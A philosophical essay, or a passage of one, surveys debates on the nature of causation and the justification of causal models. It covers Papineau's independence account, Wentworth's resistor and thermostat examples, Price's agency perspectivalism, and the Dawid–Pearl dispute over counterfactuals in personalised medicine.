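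This reply explains how people can know that such a claim is true, but not what makes it true, which was Psillos's question.

Ismael (2018), in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, makes more progress by asking which laws could account for causal facts. Many philosophers follow Russell in assuming that the basic laws are equations describing how the state of the whole world changes from one moment to the next. She argues that such equations generally leave out causal facts.

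Her example of a washing machine shows why. Suppose one wheel always turns twice as fast as another, and the flow through the pump always rises and falls with both. An equation for the whole machine could predict every wash perfectly. But the fast wheel might drive the pump, or the slow wheel might, or the motor might drive all three separately. A mechanic can't learn from the equation whether the pump would work without the fast wheel, because the equation covers only states in which the wheels turn together. The mechanic would have to take the machine apart and turn each wheel on its own.

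According to Ismael, experimenters isolate a part of the world, act on it, record how it responds and combine what they know about the parts. This lets engineers predict the behaviour of a bridge unlike any built before. She is therefore a realist about claims about how a part of the world would respond if someone acted on it. She is much more suspicious of claims about how the whole universe might have been different, since there is only one universe to observe and nobody can act on it from outside. Unlike Russell, who took the laws for the whole as basic, she takes the rules for the parts, which she calls mechanisms, as basic.

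One objection is that a good physical theory allows the parts it describes to be arranged in any way. Its laws would then cover the dismantled washing machine too, and leave out no causal information. Ismael replies that physicists know which arrangements are possible only because they know how the parts behave, so the rules for the parts still come first.

Ismael's argument gives Psillos much of what he asked for, since the rules for the parts are a kind of law and experiments support them. But accepting the argument does not commit anyone to a particular view of what those rules are. Van Fraassen could accept every experimental result and still decline to believe in objective facts about experiments that nobody performs. A Humean could say that the rules summarise how such parts behave whenever they are isolated.

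Psillos thinks that claims about unperformed experiments can be true and wants to know why, so his objection concerns only how complete the theory is. His question would threaten the use of causal models if the answer were that no such claim is ever true.

### Success as evidence

Philosophers of science have a well-known argument from success to truth. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, put it forward in the 1970s by saying that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. In general form, the no-miracles argument is:

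1. A theory makes many correct predictions, including some about things that its authors did not use to construct it.
2. If the theory were badly wrong, this success would be an extraordinary coincidence.
3. If the theory were approximately true, the success would be no surprise.
4. So the theory is probably at least approximately true.

Van Fraassen replied that scientists abandon theories that fail, so it's no surprise that the remaining ones have succeeded. Suppose researchers try 1,000 worthless causal models, each with a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck. About 50 will pass, and someone who looks only at those 50 will be impressed. But if the researchers test the 50 in a second trial, only two or three should pass again. If most pass, luck and selection cannot explain their success.

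Models that keep predicting the effects of new interventions probably represent correctly what depends on what, at least in the conditions where people have tested them. This supports Woodward's minimal realism. It doesn't support any particular metaphysics of causation, because Lewis and Armstrong would both expect a model with the right arrows to predict well.

Papineau starts from a narrower and more puzzling success. Researchers can sometimes infer causes from correlations alone, without intervening on anything. Pearl has called this "a gift from the gods", perhaps jokingly. Papineau thinks something in the nature of causation should explain it.

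### Two principles and their exceptions

His example concerns British adults without long-term illnesses. Suppose that researchers know the following:

- Weight and anxiety are uncorrelated.
- Weight is correlated with blood pressure.
- Anxiety is correlated with blood pressure.

They can then conclude that weight and anxiety both affect blood pressure, given two principles and the assumption that they have not left out a common cause.

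Reichenbach's principle, as Papineau calls it, is that if two variables are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. If they stay correlated when other variables are held fixed, some causal route between them avoids those variables. The faithfulness condition is the converse, that if two variables are uncorrelated, then neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

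Anxiety and blood pressure are correlated, so by Reichenbach's principle they are causally linked. Weight cannot be their common cause, since it is uncorrelated with anxiety, so one of them must affect the other. If blood pressure affected anxiety, whatever links weight to blood pressure would also link weight to anxiety, and by faithfulness weight and anxiety would be correlated. They are not, so anxiety affects blood pressure. By the same reasoning, weight affects blood pressure too. If the researchers had left out a common cause, such as a social class that makes people more anxious and more prone to high blood pressure, the conclusion about anxiety could be false.

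Both principles have exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen steadily since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. In quantum physics, measurements on two distant entangled particles can give correlated results that no common cause can explain in the usual way.

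Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel, as they could in Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills and blood clots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill directly causes 3 extra clots per 10,000 women, that pregnancy causes 6, and that half of the women who do not take the pill become pregnant. For every 10,000 women who take it, the pill then causes 3 clots directly and prevents 3 by preventing pregnancies, so it is uncorrelated with clots. Pregnancy is correlated with both the pill and clots. A researcher who trusted the two principles would conclude that the pill and clots both affect pregnancy, as weight and anxiety affect blood pressure.

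Papineau gives an even simpler case from Pearl. A bell rings if two fair coins land the same way up. Each coin helps determine whether the bell rings, but the chance of ringing is one half whichever way that coin lands, so neither coin is correlated with the ringing.

These exceptions rule out explaining the principles' success by saying that causation simply is a certain pattern of correlations. Papineau himself defended a version of this view in 1992 and 2001. If it were right, the two principles would hold by definition and effects could not cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but it is clearly possible. So a good explanation has to show why the principles usually hold and why they sometimes fail.

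### Laws with independent background factors

Papineau's answer uses equations like those of a causal model. Measure weight, anxiety and blood pressure in suitable units above or below the average, and suppose that:

- Weight = U1
- Anxiety = U2
- Blood pressure = Weight + Anxiety + U3

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a separate toss of a fair coin sets each of the background factors U1, U2 and U3 to +1 or −1.

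Someone could rearrange the equations so that blood pressure comes first:

- Blood pressure = V1, where V1 = U1 + U2 + U3
- Weight = Blood pressure + V2, where V2 = −U2 − U3
- Anxiety = Blood pressure + V3, where V3 = −U1 − U3

The new equations give the same values for every person, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either set. But the new background factors are not independent. V2 is −2 when U2 and U3 are both +1, which has probability one quarter. Among people whose V1 is 3, all three original factors are +1, so V2 is certain to be −2. Learning U1, by contrast, gives no information about U2 or U3.

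Papineau proposes that this difference is where causation gets its direction. X causes Y if X comes before Y in a system of laws that meets three conditions:

- The system is recursive, which means that the variables have an order and each law fixes a variable from earlier ones and a background factor.
- The laws are deterministic.
- The background factors are independent of one another.

Modellers usually assume that background factors are independent because this makes their calculations possible. Papineau turns the assumption into an account of what causation is.

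Reichenbach's principle then follows for any variables that such a system covers. Of the background factors, weight depends only on U1 and anxiety only on U2. U1 and U2 are independent, so weight and anxiety are uncorrelated. Blood pressure depends on all three factors, so it can be correlated with both. In general, two variables can be correlated only if they share a background factor. They share one only if one variable is an ancestor of the other or they have a common ancestor, and on Papineau's account an ancestor is a cause.

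The account does not entail faithfulness, but it explains why faithfulness usually holds. Variables that share background factors will normally be correlated unless the numbers in the laws happen to cancel, which the account allows but gives no reason to expect.

In the exceptions to Reichenbach's principle, no such system produced the correlation. The laws for bread prices relate each year's price to the previous year's price, not to the sea level in the same year. On most interpretations of quantum theory, no laws determine the results of measurements on entangled particles. Entangled particles normally interact with their surroundings before such correlations can show up in ordinary objects, so Papineau thinks the principles remain a safe guide outside carefully controlled experiments.

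Selecting a sample by a common effect can also destroy the independence of the background factors. Among people whose blood pressure is +1 in the example, two of the three factors must be +1 and the other −1. Two thirds of these people have an anxiety score of +1, but all of those with a weight score of −1 do. Weight and anxiety are therefore correlated in this group, though neither affects the other. Recruiting a study's patients from a blood-pressure clinic could produce this kind of misleading correlation.

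### How much the explanation assumes

Papineau's account fills a gap, because many philosophers use causal models to analyse particular causal claims, such as whether smoking caused one woman's cancer, but say little about what gives the arrows their direction. His account also fits Russell's observation that physicists' equations contain no causes. The independence it relies on holds among large-scale variables with everything else counted as background, so someone looking only at the equations of fundamental physics would miss it. Papineau thinks systems with this independence are widespread, because physicists explain the behaviour of heat with a similar combination of deterministic laws and independent starting conditions.

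The main difficulty for Papineau's account is that systems with independent background factors are too easy to construct. For example, the two models that fit the kidney stone table, one with a confounder and one with a mediator, can both have independent background factors. Papineau admits that people can contrive systems whose order runs against the real causal order. He would exclude some because their equations are not genuine laws, and others because they do not fit into a larger system with more variables. His account therefore depends heavily on what counts as a genuine law, and he deliberately leaves the nature of laws open. Armstrong and a Humean could both accept it and still disagree about what laws are.

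### Papineau on interventionism

Papineau also criticises philosophers who explain causation by what follows from people's actions. Ordinary actions are often not interventions in the technical sense. Suppose that school funding and family wealth both affect children's exam results. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose an expensive school, so the correlation between their choice and the results exaggerates the effect of the school. An intervention would break the link between wealth and school choice, but Papineau argues that "intervention" is then just a technical term for holding the other causes fixed. This counts against anyone who thinks that acting is enough to reveal causes, which Woodward never claimed.

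Papineau has a better objection to Woodward's own theory, which he regards as close to the view that causation is a pattern of correlations. Woodward also identifies causes by correlations, but only those that would hold under interventions. Papineau wonders why Woodward does not use correlations to identify the other causes that his definition mentions too, which would remove the circularity. But then the theory would fail wherever correlations mislead, and Papineau thinks it may already do so. In the invented example, if a lottery decided which women took the pill, clots would be equally common in both groups.

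Woodward answers that the pill is a contributing cause, because it would make a difference if a further intervention held pregnancy fixed. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that this answer still assumes that other effects do not cancel. The dispute matters if the aim is to define causation, but a woman deciding whether to take the pill can use either the lottery's result or the result with pregnancy held fixed, whichever fits her case.

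### Whether researchers need the explanation

Papineau's explanation has some practical value. Woodward suggests that people can often interpret claims about the ontology of causation as advice about method. Interpreted this way, Papineau's explanation implies that researchers should check that their background factors are independent before drawing causal conclusions from correlations. They should be wary of comparing two trends that both rise over time, and of samples selected by a common effect. An oracle who confirmed this theory would therefore help Woodward's cardiologist a little more than one who confirmed Armstrong's. But statisticians already gave this advice, having learned it from studies that went wrong.

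Causal inference succeeds because the background factors in ordinary large-scale systems are mostly independent. Scientists can look for evidence for and against this. Papineau adds that causation consists in systems of laws with this feature, which Norton would regard as a decision about what to call causation. Even if Papineau were wrong, and causes were powers that merely tend to accompany such systems, the background factors would still be mostly independent, and researchers who inferred causes from correlations would succeed and fail in the same cases.

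## Whether causes depend on the point of view of agents

Norton's comparison of causes with weeds suggests that causes depend on the people who look for them, since a plant is a weed only because somebody doesn't want it. The pragmatic defence justifies causal models by their usefulness to people who act, but usefulness alone doesn't imply that causes depend on those people. A tide table is useful only to people with business at the coast, yet the tides don't depend on them. To find out whether causation depends on agents, one has to separate the parts of a causal model that its users choose from the parts they don't.

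### One resistor in two circuits

In *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, John Wentworth (2019) discusses an example from Steven Byrnes about a resistor, a component that limits electric current. One engineer connects a resistor of 1 kΩ (a thousand ohms) to a supply that always provides 1 volt, and a current of 1 mA (a thousandth of an amp) flows. Another engineer connects an identical resistor to a supply that always provides 1 mA, and the voltage across it is 1 volt. The voltage and current are the same in both circuits, but the first engineer would say that the voltage causes the current, and the second would say that the current causes the voltage.

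Ohm's law holds in both circuits, so it can't show which of them is right. Their causal models are:

- Voltage supply: Voltage = Knob setting, and Current = Voltage ÷ Resistance
- Current supply: Current = Knob setting, and Voltage = Current × Resistance

These models give different predictions for one of the two obvious interventions:

| What the engineer does | With the voltage supply | With the current supply |
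|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| Replaces the resistor with one of 2 kΩ | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |
| Doubles the knob setting | 2 V, 2 mA | 2 V, 2 mA |

Both engineers are right about their own circuits. If they exchanged models, each would make a wrong prediction about replacing the resistor.

The engineers choose which interventions to ask about. Wentworth thinks this choice is mostly up to people, although some questions belong together because a little information is enough to answer all of them. For example, anyone who knows the resistance and the supply's setting can answer any question about voltage and current in these circuits. Questions about the weight of the parts, or about whether the number of protons in a wire is divisible by three, need different information. But people don't choose the answers. If an engineer with a voltage supply puts in the larger resistor,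 the current will fall to 0.5 mA even if she wants it to stay at 1 mA.

The direction of the arrow depends on the supply as well as the resistor. McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that anyone who analyses causation with causal models is committed to a three-part relation between a cause, an effect and something else. In the circuits, the third item can be the rest of the circuit. This kind of relativity doesn't involve agents, just as Leeds is north of London and south of Edinburgh whatever anyone thinks.

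### Thermostats

Feedback makes the choice of variables matter more. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a current supply is usually a voltage supply with a controller that measures the current and adjusts the voltage to keep the current constant. When the engineer puts in the 2 kΩ resistor, the current starts to fall, and the controller raises the voltage until the current is back at 1 mA. Inside the box, the voltage affects the current and the current affects the later voltage. The engineer's simpler model still predicts the final readings correctly as long as the supply can provide enough voltage. If its maximum is 10 V, a 20 kΩ resistor will carry only 0.5 mA, and the supply will behave like a voltage supply.

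Wentworth's example of feedback is a thermostat. Suppose a room's temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus 5 degrees for every litre of fuel the boiler burns per hour, and someone has set the thermostat to 20 degrees. When it is 10 degrees outside, the boiler burns 2 litres an hour, and when it is 0 degrees, it burns 4. The room is always at 20 degrees, so fuel use and room temperature are uncorrelated in the records, although burning fuel heats the room.

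A person who lives there can use a model with a single arrow from the dial to the room's temperature. If she turns the dial to 22 on the freezing day, the boiler burns 4.4 litres and the room reaches 22 degrees. A repairman needs a model that includes the fuel and the weather. If he disconnects the thermostat on the freezing day and fixes the fuel at 2 litres, the room falls to 10 degrees. So cold weather has a large effect on the room's temperature when someone holds the fuel fixed, but none while the thermostat works.

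Wentworth says the purpose of a feedback controller is to make a system behave, if we ignore the details, as if it had a different causal structure. He still thinks some simple models of the house are wrong, such as one in which the room's later warmth causes the person to turn the dial.

Strevens has also objected that Woodward's account makes causal facts relative to a perspective. According to *Interventionism Defended*, Woodward accepts that X can be a cause of Y relative to one perspective, but denies that this leads to the relativity that worries Strevens. The thermostat example supports Woodward. The resident and the repairman are asking different questions about the same house. They use different variables and hold different things fixed, but neither has to reject the other's predictions.

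### The agency theory

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that causation is tied to agents much more closely than this. The basic idea of their theory is that A causes B if bringing about A would be a means for an agent to bring about B. Price's *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014) defends and revises the theory.

Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. On a common account, a tomato is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions. Philosophers call colour a secondary quality because this account explains it by the response it produces in people. Menzies and Price thought causation was also a secondary quality, but explained by what people can do rather than by what they see.

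Menzies and Price's theory looks circular, like Woodward's, because bringing something about is already a kind of causing. They answered that children learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, without first needing a concept of causation, just as they learn what "looks red" means from samples of red.

Price now prefers to answer that he isn't trying to define causation. His project, which he calls philosophical anthropology, is to explain why creatures like us think and talk in causal terms. The people he studies have to be agents, but they don't have to think of themselves as agents, so he can describe their actions in causal language without assuming that they already have the concept he is explaining. This avoids the circle but leaves open what causation is, and Price thinks that philosophers should ask about human thought and language instead.

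### Price's argument about direction

In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake discuss why causes normally come before their effects. On a view they call Hume's semantic conventionalism, "cause" is just our word for the earlier of two regularly connected events. But this view doesn't explain why people can plan for tomorrow and not for yesterday.

Price's explanation starts from how people make decisions. A person deciding what to do treats some matters as open and everything else as fixed. She must treat as fixed whatever she knows or could find out before she decides, because she can't know in advance whether something will happen and also regard it as up to her. People have memories and records of the past but not of the future, so they hold the past fixed and look for the results of their choices in the future.

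Memories and records exist because disorder tends to increase over time, but the basic laws of physics treat the two directions of time nearly alike. There might therefore be regions of the universe where disorder increases towards what we call the past. Creatures living there would presumably remember what we call the future. When one billiard ball hits another, we say that the motion of the first caused the motion of the second. If these creatures could observe the collision, they would see it as we see a film run backwards, with the second ball rolling in and setting the first one moving, so they would say that the motion of the second ball was the cause.

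Price's argument is:

1. Such creatures are possible.
2. They would think that causes run from what we call the future to what we call the past.
3. Their perspective would be as valid as ours.
4. So the direction of causation depends on one's perspective.

This view is called perspectivalism. In their 1993 article, Menzies and Price held a weaker view. They thought that only creatures with no power to act, such as intelligent trees, would differ from us about causes.

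Price compares causes with foreigners. People on each side of a border correctly call the people on the other side foreigners. Foreigners are real, and officials can count them, but which people are foreigners depends on who is speaking.

Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, develops a similar idea without reversed creatures. On her account, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if deciding to take it for the sake of staying dry is adequate grounds for believing that she will. The phrase "for the sake of" matters because, in the umbrella diary, the neighbour's decision to carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but someone who carried one to make it rain would have no good reason to expect rain. Fernandes argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for past outcomes they are trying to bring about, so causes don't run backwards.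 She traces this to asymmetries of evidence and entropy, a measure of disorder. Her account therefore refers to agents, but it explains the direction of causation by physical facts that agents didn't create.

### Woodward's charge of subjectivity

Woodward thinks the agency theory makes causation too subjective. He holds that the relationships people use to get results would exist even if nobody could use them, cared about them or had ever lived. Otherwise people would need "god-like powers" to create connections by taking an interest in them. He also asks why people and other animals should bother to distinguish causes from mere correlates if only correlations really existed.

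Price replies that sunsets were red before anything had eyes, even if redness is a secondary quality, because we apply our own standards when we talk about the distant past. Likewise, we can say there were causes before there were agents. A concept that depends on its user's situation can also be useful. For example, no place on earth is "here" in itself, but a hiker with a perfect map still has to work out where she is before she can use it.

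Price adds that Woodward's own account lets people's interests affect causal judgments. Suppose a patient dies because a doctor did not prescribe antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could also have saved the patient by bringing the right drug, but nobody counts the stranger's absence as a cause of the death. Woodward explains that people don't regard the visit as a serious possibility, and admits that this makes some causal judgments slightly subjective. Price sees this as an everyday version of the difference between us and the reversed creatures.

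The example gives Price less support than he suggests. Everyone can agree that the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought the drug. People disagree only about whether this is worth mentioning, just as two engineers might disagree about which questions to ask about a circuit. But the reversed creatures would disagree with us about the answer to the same question.

Price accepts Woodward's point that free actions are not always interventions, as the placebo effect shows. He compares learning this to learning that a tie can look a different colour in unusual light. People begin by trusting what they see, or what follows their actions, and later learn when to correct their judgments. These corrections make the agency theory more accurate, but they are possible only if the first judgments can be wrong. Price agrees that they can, and says the dispute is over whether the standard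 of correctness rests on anything more than what agents have in common.

### Ismael on how concepts depend on their users

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, accepts for the sake of argument that reversed creatures are possible, but thinks that Price draws the wrong conclusion from them. She distinguishes three ways in which a concept can depend on the people who use it:

- A sentence can contain a word whose reference changes with the speaker, as "here" does.
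- The truth of a sentence can depend on something in the context that no word in it refers to. For example, whether a shop is nearby depends on where the speaker is.
- A claim can be about the world alone, while facts about people explain why they use that concept and not some other one.

She thinks causation depends on us only in this last way. To show why the comparison with foreigners fails, she borrows Putnam's example of a distant planet where another liquid fills the seas and quenches people's thirst. Most people say this liquid isn't water, even if the inhabitants call it "water". In the same way, the reversed creatures might use the word "cause" for a different relation.

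Anyone who understands the word "foreigner" knows that it would apply to them abroad, but nothing similar is true of "cause". When Ismael described the reversed creatures to students and to friends who weren't philosophers, their opinions were divided, and many had no clear opinion. She concludes that ordinary usage doesn't settle how to apply the word in such a case, because nobody has ever needed to settle it.

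Ismael prefers a comparison with simultaneity. People talked about things happening at the same time long before physicists discovered that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous. This was a discovery about the world, not about what people meant. She thinks the direction of causation may be similar. On this view, a pattern of mutual dependence among events exists independently of us, and people give it a direction by treating some variables as given and asking how the others would respond. Pearl similarly writes that the direction comes from "the way we carve up the universe".

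The circuits show that we are not entirely free to choose this carving. An engineer who treats the current as given when she has a voltage supply will wrongly predict what happens when she replaces the resistor. Reversed creatures who watched her replace it would see the same pairs of readings in the opposite order, and would agree that the voltage stayed at 1 V while the current changed. They would disagree with us about whether her hand's movement led to the new readings or the readings led to the movement. So, as Ismael says, a good deal remains when we set aside the direction of time.

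In a comment on Ismael's work, Price argues that she has not explained why people can't affect the past. He thinks the explanation has to mention the time-asymmetry of agents, not just describe the world they live in. He may be right about why people deliberate as they do, but Ismael never denied that facts about agents belong in that explanation, only that they are part of what causal claims mean.

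### Pragmatism with objective causes

DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues against some philosophers that one can explain causation by its usefulness without being a perspectivalist, and that Price's positive argument depends on an unacceptable premise. The premise is presumably that the reversed creatures' perspective is as valid as ours, since the other premises concern only the possibility of such creatures and what they would think.

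"Valid" could mean that the creatures' causal thinking works well for them, or that their causal claims are true. Price needs the second meaning, which doesn't follow from the first. A realist can also say that the direction of causation in a region depends on which way disorder increases there. Similarly, "down" means towards the centre of the earth, so it points in nearly opposite directions in Spain and New Zealand. Spaniards and New Zealanders can both be right about which way is down without the answer depending on their point of view, and a Spaniard would be wrong to apply the Spanish direction in New Zealand. In the same way, we could be right about causes here and the creatures right about causes where they live, but they would be mistaken if they looked at our billiard table and said that the second ball moved the first.

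Price has a harder case for realists. He imagines a region connected to ours by two wormholes, which are shortcuts through space and time. If people sent two matching clocks into the region, one through each wormhole, the clocks would arrive running in opposite directions in time. What people could bring about in the region would depend on which wormhole they used. A realist can still point to the direction in which disorder increases there. If it doesn't increase in either direction, the realist can say that causation in that region has no direction, which is different from saying that the direction varies with the observer.

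It is also unclear how much we can learn from such cases. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, argue that people developed their causal concepts to exploit features of the actual world, and so should not expect these concepts to be reliable in worlds without those features. If that is right, our uncertainty about wormholes is poor evidence about the causes of blood clots or traffic jams.

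DeWitt calls his position pragmatist realism. He identifies causes through people's concerns and practices, but treats the causal relation as objective and independent of any agent's perspective. The resistor example fits this well, because people look for a particular relation when they want to replace parts, but whether that relation holds depends on the circuit. DeWitt also argues that Ismael's view is consistent with his. The two are clearly consistent if the objective relation is the pattern of dependence that she thinks exists independently of agents, but they are harder to reconcile if the direction of causation must be objective as well.

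*Causal Fictionalism* (Eagle 2023) takes a less realist view. Eagle argued in 2007 that causation is not a relation of fundamental physics but that people can't do without it in practice. He now combines this with fictionalism about causal models, which means using the models because they serve a purpose, without believing that they are literally true. In the same way, builders can draw the plans of a house as if the earth were flat.

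Fictionalism, like agnosticism about what makes causal claims true, can apply to a causal model's arrows but not to its predictions. Builders can plan a house as if the earth were flat, but the house has to stand up, and the plan works because the earth's curve is negligible over the width of a house.

### Earthquakes before there were people

Long before anyone lived on earth, tectonic plates moved and caused earthquakes. No agent could have used this connection, so it is a good test of any view on which causes depend on agents.

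Menzies and Price considered the answer that an agent able to move the plates could have brought about earthquakes. They rejected it because acting on a thing can change how it behaves. An agent strong enough to push a continent, for instance, might crack the rock. They argued instead that when an agent can bring about one event by means of another, this is because of non-causal features of the situation. Where we find similar features, we can infer a causal relation even if nobody can make use of it. Seismologists, for example, can set off small earthquakes in models of moving plates, and the real plates resemble the models.

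Woodward replied that small models often mislead. If someone copies a cliff in the same rock at a thousandth of its size in every dimension, the copy has a billionth of the weight but a millionth of the area of rock holding it up. The copy is therefore a thousand times stronger for its weight, and may stand where the real cliff would collapse. Woodward argues that the model has to resemble the real thing in its causal processes, and that Menzies and Price can't appeal to this resemblance because causation is what they are trying to explain.

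Price answers that Woodward also has to extend his causal claims to places where nobody has experimented, such as the inside of the sun. Price can use any principle that lets Woodward do this, such as the principle that the laws are the same everywhere. This is a fair reply about evidence, since a seismologist's reasons for thinking that certain forces matter at a certain scale don't depend on her philosophy of causation.

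Woodward has the simpler account of what the claim about ancient earthquakes means. His definition of an intervention doesn't mention agents, so the impact of a large meteorite could count as an intervention on a plate if it met his conditions. On his account, the claim that the plates caused earthquakes is about what would have happened after such a change, and we don't have to imagine a person making the change. Price can also say that the plates caused the earthquakes, but only by applying our standards to a time when nobody had any.

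Those standards do at least give a clear answer. Fossils and layers of rock are records of what came before them, so disorder was increasing in the same direction then as now. An observer at the time would therefore have said that the movement of the plates caused the shaking. On Price's view, reversed creatures who said that the shaking caused the movement would be just as right. A geologist who uses old earthquakes to forecast new ones can ignore that disagreement, because all the forecast's readers remember the past and have to prepare for the future.

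## Causal claims that no intervention can test

The pragmatic defence justifies causal models by predictions that people can test through intervention. Some causal claims yield no such predictions. A patient who took a drug and died might have lived without it, but nobody can go back and withhold the drug. An employer might have hired a woman if she had been a man, but no experimenter can assign people their sex. Doctors, courts and governments care about claims like these, so it matters whether the defence covers them.

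### Helped, harmed or unaffected

A patient's potential outcomes are what would happen to her with a treatment and what would happen without it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for field trials in agriculture, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to studies without random assignment. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with a drug and Y(0) is her outcome without it, with recovery counted as 1 and anything else as 0, then Y(1) − Y(0) is +1 if the drug helps her, −1 if it harms her, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe this number, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

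Suppose that in a large randomised trial 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. The trial fits both of these possibilities, and others in between:

| Type of patient | With the drug | Without the drug | Share if the drug is safe | Share if the drug is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Recovers | Does not | 20% | 60% |
| Harmed | Does not | Recovers | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers | 40% | 0% |
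| Recovers neither way | Does not | Does not | 40% | 0% |

The limits follow from arithmetic. The 60% who recover with the drug are those it helps and those who recover either way. The 40% who recover without it are those it would harm and those who recover either way. The share helped is therefore 20 points larger than the share harmed. Since the share harmed must be between 0% and 40%, the drug helps between 20% and 60% of patients. Recruiting more patients would make the 60% and 40% figures more precise but would not narrow this range.

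If a proportion p of people recover with the treatment and q recover without it, the share helped is at least the larger of 0 and p − q, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q.

### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe such quantities, and that conclusions may depend on assumptions about them that nobody can check. He argued that counterfactuals are "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of actions. A doctor choosing for the next patient, about whom she knows nothing special, compares a 60% chance of recovery with the drug to a 40% chance without it. She should prescribe the drug whether it is safe or mixed. Dawid's later models use a regime indicator and contain no pairs of potential outcomes.

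He also thought the pairs were metaphysical, because they seem to imply that each patient already has a fixed response to a treatment she may never receive.

Dawid separated two questions about aspirin. Someone with a headache can ask whether aspirin will help, and someone whose headache has gone can ask whether the aspirin was responsible. The doctor faces a question like the first, which we can answer with a trial. The second is about the cause of something that has already happened, and answering it does require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

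In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Pearl answered that all scientific laws have counterfactual content. Ohm's law, for example, gives the voltage that a resistor would have had under a current other than the one measured, and nobody calls the law metaphysical for that reason. Pearl also thought Dawid faced a dilemma. Resting a conclusion on bad assumptions does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and if it does have them, people can test the assumptions by observing those consequences.

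For headaches this works quite well. Suppose people in the example above take the drug for one headache and nothing for the next. If their responses stay the same, 40% recover both times when the drug is safe, but nobody does when it is mixed. Pearl pointed out that researchers can also test the assumption of stable responses by repeating the treatment. If 60% recover because of fixed differences between people, the same 60% will recover the next time. If each person instead has a 60% chance of recovering each time, only 36% will recover both times.

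But a patient with a deadly disease does not get a second try. Pearl's dilemma also leaves out conclusions whose consequences don't test them. For example, a court that blames a drug for a death may order the maker to pay damages, and nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the court was right.

Pearl compared Dawid's caution to banning division for fear of dividing by zero. He later granted, in *Causation and decision* (2022), that Dawid's framework can handle the effects of interventions. But he argued that because it excludes counterfactuals, it cannot address personalised decisions, the causes of past events, or much of the analysis of mediators.

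### Combining a trial with a survey

Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, proposed a way to learn more about individuals. Their invented drug for a deadly disease has almost exactly the same results for women and men in a randomised trial. After its approval, a survey follows patients who choose for themselves whether to take it. Per 1,000 patients of each sex, the figures are:

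| | Women who survive | Men who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: everyone gets the drug | 489 | 490 |
| Trial: nobody gets the drug | 210 | 210 |
| Survey: the 700 who choose the drug | 189 | 490 |
| Survey: the 300 who avoid it | 210 | 210 |

We assume that the survey and the trial cover the same kind of people, and that a person responds to the drug the same way whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it. If all 1,000 men took the drug, 490 would survive. Among the men who chose it, 490 survived, so none of the 300 who avoided it would have survived with it. Yet 210 of those 300 did survive, so the drug would have killed them. Similarly, if nobody took the drug, only 210 men would survive. All 210 are among the men who avoided it, so none of the men who chose the drug would have lived without it, and it saved the 490 who survived. The drug therefore helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

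If all 1,000 women took the drug, 511 would die, and 511 of those who chose it did die. So every woman who avoided the drug would have survived with it, including the 90 who died. If none took it, 210 would survive, and 210 of those who avoided it did survive. So every woman who chose the drug would have died without it, including the 189 who survived. The drug therefore helps 279 of the 1,000 women and harms none.

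Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that the choice is harder for a man. The trial alone showed no difference between the sexes. The survey adds information because people's choices depend on what they know or sense about their own health. The same dependence makes surveys misleading as estimates of average effects.

This example is special because its counts coincide exactly. Other surveys only narrow the range of possible values for the share harmed. If 200 of the 700 people who chose the drug and 100 of the 300 who avoided it had survived, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

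### Whether the harm should change the decision

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They imagine doctors who take the maxim "first, do no harm" to mean that the chance of benefit must be more than three times the chance of harm. For men, the chance of benefit (49%) is less than three times the chance of harm (21%), so these doctors would withhold the drug. As a result, 210 men in 1,000 would survive, compared with 490 if they all took it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called Pearl's proposal "utterly meaningless" and worried that it would catch on, because few people look at such ideas critically.

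The survey contains useful information, but a doctor can use it without counterfactuals. She can ask a man whether he wants the drug. Among men who want it, 70% survive with it and none would survive without it, and the reverse holds for men who don't want it. These are ordinary interventional predictions for two groups of men, and researchers could check them by asking patients what they want and then assigning the drug at random. If each man gets what he wants, 700 in 1,000 survive, as in the survey. Women should all take the drug whatever they want, because 489 in 1,000 survive that way, compared with 399 when they chose for themselves.

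Dawid and Senn likewise recommend, in general terms, finding out what the individual patient wants rather than calculating how often the drug harms people like him. They also doubt that the trial and the survey would ever match closely enough for the calculation. In a large study of arthritis drugs called TARGET, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, following nearly the same plan. Even the patients who took lumiracoxib had different results in the two parts, which were much more alike than a trial and a survey are.

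This is a strong reply as far as the next patient is concerned, but knowing the share harmed still helps researchers decide what to study. In the example with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, no test could improve on giving a safe drug to everyone, which cures 60%. If the drug is mixed, a blood test that identified the people it harms would allow doctors to cure everyone. Mueller and Pearl stress this use of their method. Once researchers have found a marker, they can check it in a trial by randomising patients who have it and seeing whether the drug lowers their recovery rate.

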